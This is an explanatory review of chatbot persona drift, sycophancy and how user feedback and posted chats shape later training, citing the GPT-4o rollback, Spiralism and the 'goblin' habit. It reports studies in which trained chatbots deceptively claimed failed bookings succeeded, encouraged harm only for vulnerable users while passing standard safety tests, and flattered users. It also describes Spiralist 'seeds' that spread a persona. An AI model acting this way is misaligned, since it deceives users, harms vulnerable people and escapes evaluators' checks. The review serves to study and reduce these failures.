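Coding sessions presumably contain some thanks, but far less affection than the Stanford chat logs. The shift in *ContextEcho* suggests that a chatbot can drift from its default persona without much emotional approval from the user. Among six models that drifted, the gap was largest (0.63) on questions about relationships and the self, such as whether the user and the model were friends or whether the model thought it was conscious. It was only 0.09 on plain questions such as "What is your name?"

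This makes it harder to attribute every chatbot claim of friendship or consciousness to the user's affection. But *ContextEcho* doesn't test whether approval changes a chatbot's stance. None of its 25 questions contains a false belief that the model could endorse, and the researchers didn't vary how much praise the sessions contained. Approval could still contribute to delusional spirals even if it isn't needed for this change of style.

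The results also seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed within the Assistant's normal range in simulated coding chats of up to 15 turns. Differences between models can't fully explain the conflict, because both studies included Qwen 3 32B. It stayed near the Assistant in the simulated chats, but in *ContextEcho* it had a gap of 0.469 and drifted in all 57 sessions. Conversation length is also an unlikely explanation, because the shift appeared early in some Claude models.

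The most likely reason is that the studies measured different kinds of replies. Lu and colleagues measured the model while it was answering coding questions, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about the model itself. When Ding and colleagues asked factual questions instead, such as what 7 times 8 is, the gap was zero for 21 of 22 models. A coding session may change how a model answers questions about itself, such as whether it gets tired of bugs, without changing its technical answers.

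The two measures also diverged when Ding and colleagues steered Qwen back towards the Assistant along Lu and colleagues' axis. Its activations moved as intended, but its answers did not score any higher. Ding and colleagues tested only one layer and a few steering strengths, so another setting might work.

### Reminding the chatbot who it is

Developers can also try to correct the persona without ending the session. Ding and colleagues' anchor is a short scripted exchange that they insert into the context once. It states that the model is an AI with no aesthetic preferences, no experience of continuity between sessions and no personal opinions about the user. It then shows an example request answered with a single computer command and no explanation.

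They compared it with unrelated exchanges of the same structure, using Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions:

| Text inserted into the context | Mean score (0–3) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.54 |
| Note headings | 1.90 |
| Unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions, given twice without the example | 2.99 |

The anchor's effect lasted for around 100 further messages, while the effect of a reminder of the session's original goal faded. But the anchor's near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the exchange practically supplies the right answer. It states that the model has no preferences, and the judge gives higher scores to answers that disclaim preferences.

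Even a few unit conversions raised the score by almost half a point, which suggests that any short, businesslike exchange can restore some of the usual style. In a separate test on strict output formats, such as a table with an exact header, the model succeeded 82.1% of the time with no insertion, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the unit conversions.

The September 2026 study by Leins and colleagues compared the effects of timing and content in reminders of a model's role. Reminders given only when ratings of the conversation showed that the model had slipped worked no better than reminders on a fixed schedule. Content mattered much more than timing, since corrections tailored to the behaviour that had slipped worked far better than repeating the whole role description.

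Those corrections had an advantage similar to the anchor's, because the model that wrote them received ratings for each of the 18 symptoms on the same scale the researchers used to measure success. The method also takes a lot of computation, since four models had to rate the conversation after every four messages. And the aim was to keep a model in the role of a student with ADHD. Bringing a chatbot back from a shared delusion may be harder, because the user may resist the correction.

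*Lost in Delusion* is more relevant to that problem. Having the model assess the user's distress before replying reduced harmful help overall, but not when the user was delusional. The model confirmed delusions less when it first checked for delusional beliefs and had guidance on how to respond.

The check was unreliable. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were distressed but not delusional, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages. Qwen3-30B-A3B did much better, and frontier models might do better still. But false alarms can do harm. If the chatbot suddenly questions the grip on reality of someone who is grieving or worried about work, he might stop confiding in it, or in anyone.

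*AI Psychosis* (2026) tests software that scores how delusional the user's latest message is before each reply, then gives the chatbot the score and tells it to respond accordingly. This weakened the escalation of delusional language in simulated conversations, where GPT-5 imitated the writing of real Reddit users. A simulated user may be easier to calm than a real person who has spent weeks on a theory.

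Corrections don't always work, even without a resistant user. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, the researchers interrupted some sessions with a neutral summary, an instruction to disregard earlier self-descriptions, or a flat contradiction of them. The number of emotional motifs did not fall significantly afterwards. Corrections can also go too far. Using FIGS, Pulipaka and colleagues found that an accuracy-first prompt made Gemini 3.8 Flash much colder.

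### Should the chatbot suggest a new chat?

A product could instead limit the length of conversations or invite users to start a new one. Published tests of this in delusional conversations are hard to find, but the replay experiments suggest that the effect may depend on the model.

In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o gave much riskier replies to the simulated user Lee when it had 50 turns of his history, so a fresh chat would probably have helped. GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer replies with the same history, probably because the history showed that Lee was unwell. A forced restart would have removed that evidence, and the model would have gone back to treating his claims as a metaphor. For a model like this, ending the chat could bring back a milder form of the original problem.

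Restarting also removes the context built up in the conversation, and *ContextEcho* gives a rough idea of how much that context helps in coding. It compared how well models filled in the details of their next action when given text from the real session or from an unrelated one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the real session raised the score by 0.15 to 0.22 in three models. Counting unusable replies as zero reduced the gains to 0.07–0.14, and only one model's gain remained statistically significant. The loss is harder to measure in emotional conversations, where a user who has explained a bereavement once may not want to explain it again.

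A restart is also easy to undo. A user who wants the old persona back can paste in a description of it or ask the chatbot to look up the previous conversation, and the memory feature may restore some of it automatically. To interrupt a spiral, the software would have to leave out the memories that came from it while keeping enough to recognise a user in danger. For example, it would need to keep a note that the user has stopped sleeping but leave out his claim to have broken the world's encryption.

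### How long does "temporary" last?

Some changes disappear with the next message. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message largely predicts a model's position on the Assistant Axis, so a practical question may be enough to bring back the usual tone. Other changes last as long as the chat because the text that supports them stays in the context. A theory the chatbot has endorsed probably lasts this way more often than a mystical tone does, since the chatbot can keep treating the theory as true while it helps with a spreadsheet.

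Still others last until someone deletes the stored memory. To measure these, researchers could let a product write its own memories after a conversation that had drifted and after a similar one that had not, then ask the same question in a new chat. If s is how strongly the reply supports the user's belief, the drift carried over is

s(memories from the drifted chat) − s(memories from the other chat)

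They could then delete the memories and ask again. Apart from random variation, the difference should disappear if the product has removed everything it saved and the developer hasn't changed the model in the meantime. None of the studies above included this test, although companies with memory features could easily run it.

Deleting the memories would still leave the user's belief, any text he had copied elsewhere, and any transcript the developer had already collected for training.

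## How can conversations enter a model's training?

When a chat ends, its transcript often stays on the developer's servers. Whether it affects a later model depends on what the developer's terms allow, which chats the developer selects and how it trains on them.

### What the companies may train on

The table gives the terms for ordinary consumer accounts as of late 2025. The companies revise these terms often, so anyone who wants to opt out should check the current settings.

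| Company | May it train on consumer chats by default? | How a user can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat |
| Anthropic | The user chooses, but the 2025 notice showed the switch already on | Turn the switch off, or use an incognito chat |
| Google | Yes, for adults | Turn off "Keep Activity", or use a temporary chat |
| Meta | Yes | No general switch, though users in the EU and UK can file an objection |

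OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't train on most business customers' chats by default. Anthropic didn't train on consumer chats by default until it changed its terms in August 2025. If users allow training, Anthropic can keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The permission covers new chats and old ones the user reopens.

Opting out of training doesn't cover feedback. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up on one reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, which could be thousands of messages long.

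Permission to train on chats doesn't establish whether or how a company does so. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote that post-training still relied mainly on fixed collections of examples and ratings from expert annotators. Most of these researchers worked at Meta, so they had some knowledge of industry practice, but companies publish little about which user chats they select or how much weight they give them in training.

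### From a click to a reward model

Suppose a chatbot shows a user two replies and he picks one. The developer can use his choice to train a reward model (another name for the preference model described earlier), which gives each reply a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If users choose an agreeable reply over a cautious one three times in four, the agreeable reply gets a score about 1.1 higher. Reinforcement learning then rewards agreement in the new replies the chatbot writes during training.

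Conversations can influence a chatbot through a reward model, even if the chatbot is never trained on them directly. This influence is hard to remove because the reward model could learn from thousands of ordinary conversations that people approve of agreement. Deleting the conversations that show persona drift wouldn't remove that pattern from the data.

Only users who click contribute to the feedback score. The developer then decides which clicks to include and how much weight to give the score against other goals, such as accuracy. Users probably tend to approve of chats that have drifted. For example, someone who believes he has made a historic discovery is likely to approve of a reply that confirms it, and the click doesn't record how the conversation led to that reply.

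A user's later change of mind may not correct their earlier feedback either. OpenAI's support recommended that Allan Brooks give a thumbs-down, but that would have left any earlier approval in place. The best-known case in which training on user feedback may have gone wrong is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which the next section covers.

### Chats as examples to imitate

A developer can also train a chatbot directly on replies from real chats, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Training adjusts the weights to make the chatbot's replies in the selected chats more probable. The result depends heavily on which chats the developer selects.

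Suppose a developer has 100,000 chats, of which 500 (0.5%) have drifted. Users approve of 10% of the ordinary chats and 30% of the drifted ones. If the developer keeps only the approved chats, it has 9,950 ordinary ones and 150 drifted ones, so drifted chats make up about 1.5% of the set. A filter that catches 90% of the drifted chats leaves 15 of them, about 0.15% of the set.

More generally, let d be the share of all chats that have drifted, k how many times as often they win approval, and m the fraction of them that the filter misses. If the filter leaves ordinary chats alone, the final share of drifted chats is

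dkm / (dkm + 1 − d)

This is higher than d whenever km is greater than 1. With k = 3, the filter has to catch more than two-thirds of the drifted chats to bring their share below the original 0.5%.

Drifted chats also make up a larger share of the text than of the chat count, because they tend to be long. Jin and colleagues report an average of 2.54 turns per conversation in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations in the Stanford logs, whose users all reported harm, averaged about 82 messages, or 41 turns. At those lengths, the 150 drifted chats would supply about a fifth of all turns in the approved set, and the 15 that got past the filter would supply about 2.4%. A developer could avoid this by taking only a few turns from each chat.

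Nobody outside the companies knows how well their filters work. Steven Adler tried OpenAI safety tools on Brooks's transcript, and a filter built on those tools might well have removed it. Subtler drift is harder to catch, because a filter that checks a few messages at a time would miss a gradual change of stance.

Developers can also use bad conversations as examples of what a model should avoid, as Anthropic did with its synthetic pushback scenarios. Sycophantic chats then influence the next model's weights, but the training pushes it away from sycophancy.

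### Follow-up messages as feedback

Most users never click a feedback button, but they do reply. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat into types. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% retried a request with some feedback, and 5% repeated the same request. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were retries with feedback.

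The researchers turned these follow-ups into training data. For example, when a user asked for more detail, a model rewrote its earlier reply to add it. The researchers used the rewrite as the preferred reply and the original as the rejected one. They did not use praise to create these pairs.

An early cautious reply in a spiral would therefore do more to teach the next model agreeableness than the later, drifted replies. When the invented earthquake enthusiast receives his first cautious reply, he might write "You're being dismissive, please take this seriously." A classifier would probably count that as feedback, the model would write a warmer version, and training would favour that version over the cautious one. Later, when the chatbot is calling the formula a breakthrough and the user is delighted, there would be no complaint to prompt a rewrite.

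Jin and colleagues used two filters. One discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, to avoid learning from harmful follow-ups. The other removed pairs of low overall quality. The researchers found such filtering essential for learning from noisy conversations.

But the reward model's input also included a "user persona", which here means a summary of the user's preferences based on his past conversations. If the summary showed that the earthquake enthusiast wanted enthusiastic support for his theories, the warmer reply could pass the filter because it matched that preference. A fluent, well-organised endorsement of a false theory might also pass the general quality filter.

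Jin and colleagues also tested a method that needs no feedback. For each request, a model wrote 64 replies, and the reward model scored them in light of the user persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies became a training pair. A user's enthusiasm could still affect training indirectly, by shaping the persona's summary of what he likes. For example, some users repeatedly asked for role-play with recurring characters, and the researchers treated this as a preference to learn.

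Both methods train the model to increase

log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x,p) / π₀(y⁺|x,p)) − log(π(y⁻|x,p) / π₀(y⁻|x,p))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ the rejected one, x the conversation and p the user persona. π is a reply's probability under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply the model learns the preference. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero. It grows as the preferred reply becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

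Because the user's summary, p, is one of the inputs, the model can learn to agree with users whose summaries suggest that they want agreement, while staying firm with everyone else. Its weights would have changed, but a new user with no history might notice little difference. In a WildChat sample of 5,000, the summaries indicated a preference for serious, formal replies in 84.5% of cases and for casual, friendly ones in 4.9%, so most users seemed to want something quite unlike a mystical companion.

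For this training set, the researchers kept only the users' messages and replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because they didn't want to train a Llama model on GPT's output. A drifted reply from ChatGPT could therefore affect the training only through the user's response to it.

A model trained with user-based rewards won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, after an adjustment for length. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, and training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. These results show that users' follow-ups contain useful information, which gives companies a reason to train on them, but not whether the model became more willing to endorse a user's false beliefs.

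### Learning a style from complaints

In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train separate styles of assistance. They call these styles personas, though the styles are narrower than the characters discussed so far. In one experiment the styles were warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. In another, a tutor either explained things directly or guided the student with questions.

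Each style had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose main weights stayed fixed. The adapter's model wrote a reply and received feedback. A fixed copy of the original model then read the feedback and a description of the desired style, and its probabilities for each next token became the target. Training minimised

(1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ Σₜ KL(teacherᵢₜ ‖ studentᵢₜ)

KL measures how far the adapter's probabilities are from the target at token t of reply i, and N is the total number of tokens in the replies. The gate gᵢ is 1 if the reply needs improvement and 0 if it doesn't, so satisfactory replies add nothing to the loss.

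In this system, as in the rewrites by Jin and colleagues, weights change in response to dissatisfaction rather than praise. Approval still matters indirectly, because training keeps changing the replies that users reject until they stop rejecting them. If a user objects to every doubt about his theory, training on his feedback will leave only replies that express no doubt.

Shen and colleagues didn't test this. All of their feedback came from a Qwen model rather than live users. The model wrote the critiques and played the tutoring students, whose next message served as feedback. According to other models acting as judges, the trained styles fitted the assigned preferences better than prompting did. The researchers chose the list of styles in advance, and a small classifier selected from it for each request, so a user couldn't create a new mystical persona. A developer could remove an unwanted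 style's adapter without retraining the main model.

### Spiralism and texts for future models

A chat can also enter a model's training data from outside the developer's records, if the user posts it online and a company collects the page for pre-training. Some users have posted chats for this purpose.

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), independent AI safety researcher Adele Lopez read through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. She found users posting remarkably similar texts about AI awakening, recursion and "the Spiral", a term that varies in meaning but often stands for AI self-awareness or unity. She called this loose ideology "Spiralism". Most of the cases seemed to have started with GPT-4o, and Lopez regards psychosis as the exception among them.

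Many users then began projects that their chatbots had suggested. CivAI, a non-profit that noticed the phenomenon independently, reports in *Parasitic AI* that about 30% of the cases it examined led to a project. Lopez calls short prompts that bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot "seeds". She tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. "Spores" are longer descriptions that let a user restore a particular persona, much like the text that a user in the Stanford logs pasted into new chats.

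The projects also included long manifestos. Lopez writes that an explicit purpose of many was to put Spiralism into the training data of the next generation of models. However, in the comments under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she left some room to doubt whether "trying" and "hoping" are the right words for what the personas do.

The scale is uncertain. In the same comments, Lopez said she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The Verge later reported an estimate of 10,000, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026). Posts dropped sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, though Lopez said about half of the accounts she had originally recorded were still active.

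On this route, the user makes the first selection by deciding what to post. One commenter objected that Lopez pays too little attention to that decision. If people believe they are helping a sentient being in trouble, they will naturally post its manifesto, and the text spreads because of their belief rather than any special wording. The most convincing conversations are therefore the most likely to appear online, while a chat in which the chatbot calmly declined to be awakened probably stays private.

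Later filters make the posts less likely to enter training data. Moderators of ordinary Reddit communities quickly removed them, which pushed users to set up their own communities. SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi* notes that many accounts had almost no readers. A developer who selected web pages by popularity would therefore miss most of their output. Removing duplicates would leave fewer copies of the widely copied seeds. Spiralist texts are also easy to recognise, since many contain alchemical symbols that Lopez considers a good sign of this kind of persona.

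She recommends that AI companies remove Spiralist material from training data. Another commenter doubted that this would be enough, because the ingredients are much older, including "Sydney", the unruly persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Google's LaMDA, which the engineer Blake Lemoine believed was sentient. Even if a company deleted every mention of the Spiral, a model could still combine these into something similar under another name. SMARTmania points out that articles about Spiralism also describe the persona. A filter aimed at manifestos might miss these articles.

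### Does text about AI change a model's character?

Experiments suggest that a model can learn to imitate a chatbot from descriptions of its behavior. In *Taken Out of Context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. When later prompted to respond as Pangolin, the models could answer in German without having seen any examples of Pangolin's responses. This required training on many paraphrases of each description.

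In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues continued a model's pre-training on invented documents that described Claude as prone to gaming its reward but didn't demonstrate the behaviour. The model became more sycophantic. Later post-training removed the most severe effects.

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

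So a later model could plausibly pick up something from posted conversations. But these researchers deliberately added large numbers of documents, and Spiralist posts are a tiny part of the web. If 10,000 accounts had each posted 100,000 words, which is probably an overestimate, the total would be about 1.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the roughly 15 trillion that Meta trained Llama 3 on. Such a small share makes a general change of character less likely, though a model may still draw on rare text when a conversation closely resembles it.

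Models can also produce a Spiral persona without training on those posts. Lopez brought out similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 3 4B, whose training data end in August 2024, before her first known case that November. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the Assistant Axis seems to exist in pre-trained models, with mystical characters at the end opposite the Assistant.

Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, another account of the Verge report, describes a further test in which Lopez asked successive versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and 2025 the same question ten times each. Mentions of spirals increased tenfold over the months. Ten answers per version is a small sample, but if the increase is real, Spiralist posts probably weren't the main cause, because they became common only in April 2025 and had little time to reach the training data. A change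 in how OpenAI post-trained the model is a likelier explanation.

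## Has user approval changed a chatbot's trained persona?

User approval has probably changed a chatbot's trained persona in at least one case. In April 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the model flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. This feedback seems to have changed the persona for every user. The longer path, in which a chat drifts, enters the training data and makes a later model more agreeable, is much harder to document. The evidence for it comes from experiments and an accident involving goblins, each of which covers only part of the path.

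### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

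The new system prompt changed only the model's context, while the rollback replaced its weights. A user who started a new chat that weekend could see the flattering persona in the first reply, so drift within a conversation can't explain the problem.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which score things like whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. A simple version of the combined reward is

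R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is that signal's weight. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while a signal based on users' clicks scores the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02. The main signal favours honesty as much as before, but training now pushes the model towards flattery.

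These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes much the same thing. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In what it called an early assessment, the company said it believes that this and other changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that data caused.

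### Why the tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it.

That trial was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. If a model has learned to win approval from training on clicks, it will look better in a trial that measures approval.

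Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, which was the best warning OpenAI had. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update because the user trial was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. This probably means that people who click thumbs-up on praise today may tire of it or regret it later, not that long, drifted chats had contaminated the training data.

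The case is therefore evidence that user feedback entered the training and that a later model changed, but not that the feedback came from chats in which the persona had drifted. OpenAI hasn't said what kinds of conversation the feedback came from, and many short, pleasant chats could have had the same effect.

It also does not establish that drift persists across chats. OpenAI said that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The *PersistBench* tests showed that beliefs stored in memory can worsen sycophancy without further training.

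The rollback also left some sycophancy in the model. Allan Brooks's conversation about pi began on 6 May, eight days after the rollback started.

### Models trained on simulated approval

Researchers had tested training on user approval before the GPT-4o update. In late 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They simulated the users because repeatedly releasing such models to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

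The experiments mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which behaved well in nearly all of the scenarios at the start. The chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies as those users might. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The updated chatbot then went through the same process again.

There were four kinds of conversation. In one that resembled therapy, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The other two involved risky personal decisions and politics.

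Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged users to take drugs, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views. Training had a similar effect on Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy test more realistic by having only some of the users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot received background text about each user, which described those who rewarded it as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give such replies to those users while treating almost everyone else properly. This still happened when the background text didn't call those users gullible.

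The preferences of 98% of users didn't override those of the other 2% because the chatbot could reply to each group differently. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart gets the most reward by giving each one what it likes.

This also makes the harm hard to find. If a chatbot misbehaves only with 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Standard tests that don't include such users may miss it too. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, their scores no longer differed from the original's.

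The models' written reasoning wasn't much help either. It nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even when that required misreading the user's situation.

### Why the safeguards only partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into each round. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it improved the models' scores on safety tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved.

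They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version they tried worked best in every scenario. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about failed bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the therapy scenario, the filter recognised most harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to encourage harm from borderline conversations that got through.

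These results are a serious warning about training on approval, but they don't show how often real people reward harmful replies, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harm didn't increase much further. So the experiment shows how feedback can change the weights, but not how drift builds up over a long chat.

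In a related finding, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the best public account of a habit spreading from one part of a chatbot's training to another. It reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The increase was even more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

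"Nerdy", a personality that users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy as elsewhere: (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage Nerdy's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other replies to the same tasks. OpenAI used the reward only when training the Nerdy personality, but as these mentions increased in replies with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without it.

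Reuse of the model's own writing probably helped the habit persist. OpenAI explains that rewarded replies contained the odd words, the model then used them more often, and some of its replies became examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

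OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

This is good evidence that a trait can spread from one persona to others and reach a later model. The evidence that recycled replies helped it spread is a little weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without them. Users chose the Nerdy personality, but the developer rewarded the creature metaphors, so this isn't an example of user reinforcement.

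The spread of goblins beyond Nerdy seems to contradict the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which harmful behaviour stayed confined to vulnerable users. The likely difference is that the other simulated users rated harmful replies badly, so training discouraged harmful behaviour towards them. OpenAI mentions no comparable penalty for goblins outside Nerdy. If this explanation is right, agreeableness learned from users who want it could also spread to other users, unless enough of them object.

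### Do people really prefer agreement?

The GPT-4o case suggests that feedback can increase sycophancy, but not that it created the tendency. The usual explanation for this tendency is that people prefer replies that agree with them, and training teaches chatbots to give such replies.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found some support for the idea that user approval can change a chatbot's trained persona. They analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic's crowd-workers had compared, using a language model to label each pair for 23 features. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although they also favoured truthful replies. The preference model that helped train Claude 2 had a similar weakness, preferring a convincing false reply to a helpful correction 45% of the time for the most difficult misconceptions.

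A newer study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), finds a weaker and less consistent preference. The researchers had a language model score how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human choices, and they separated cases in which agreement was appropriate from cases in which the user needed correcting.

| Collection | Preferred reply was more agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) |
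| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases in which the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the preferred reply was slightly more often the less agreeable one.

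Chatbot Arena may be the most relevant collection because its voters are real users of an open website, whereas the other two used crowd-workers and recruited annotators. People may be less willing to reward a correction when it concerns something they really believe. That would make user clicks a riskier reward than paid annotators' choices, though the collections also differ in their topics and models.

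### How a weak preference can have a large effect

Even a modest preference can matter a lot if training pursues it hard enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of reinforcement learning in which the trained model's probability of writing reply y to prompt x is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

Here π₀ is the probability before training, r is the reward and β measures how strongly training favors high-reward replies. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Sycophancy increases when replies that agree with a false belief are overrepresented among high-reward replies.

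In the simplest case, every agreeing reply earns the same reward, which is Δ higher than the reward for every correcting reply. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

e^(βΔ)

In HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, ignoring ties, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.35 under the usual formula for reward models. As a rough guide to scale, if a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its replies before training, this Δ would raise that share to about 26% with β = 1 and about 60% with β = 5.

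The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the average preference and applies it even when the user is wrong. A good reward model would partly distinguish cases where the user is right from cases where the user is wrong. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that data full of valid claims could still teach a broad link between agreement and reward.

The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief before training. If it had agreed in only 0.1% of its replies, the same training with β = 5 would raise this to 0.6%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost vanishes when a model consistently gives the same answer whatever the user believes. This may help explain why user approval could be more dangerous when the topic is a vague new theory of numbers than when it is the capital of France.

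Training can also increase sycophancy even when replies that correct the user receive higher rewards on average. If a few sycophantic replies receive exceptionally high rewards, they can outweigh the rest under strong training.

### Was the tendency there from the start?

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed. Some kinds of sycophancy then increased during reinforcement learning.

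Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examine this in far more detail. They tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages, where a lineage is one model's path from early pre-training to release. Each test presents a short moral story and a verdict that the researchers have written in the model's name. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives its verdict again. The effect of disagreement is

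S = P(verdict changes | user disagrees) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark)

The neutral remark is essential because some models change their verdict even without any pressure.

In most lineages, models were already yielding to users before post-training. Before OLMo-3 7B's post-training, S rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps after the developers added data containing instructions. Apertus v1 8B yielded little until its developers fine-tuned it on example replies, when S rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Between the end of pre-training and release, S typically changed by about 0.11 in either direction, so post-training doesn't always make models more sycophantic on average.

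But it largely determines which questions they yield on. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed with the planted verdict, the probability that Hermes-3 changed its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own model, built on the same version of Llama, it rose only from 49% to 60%.

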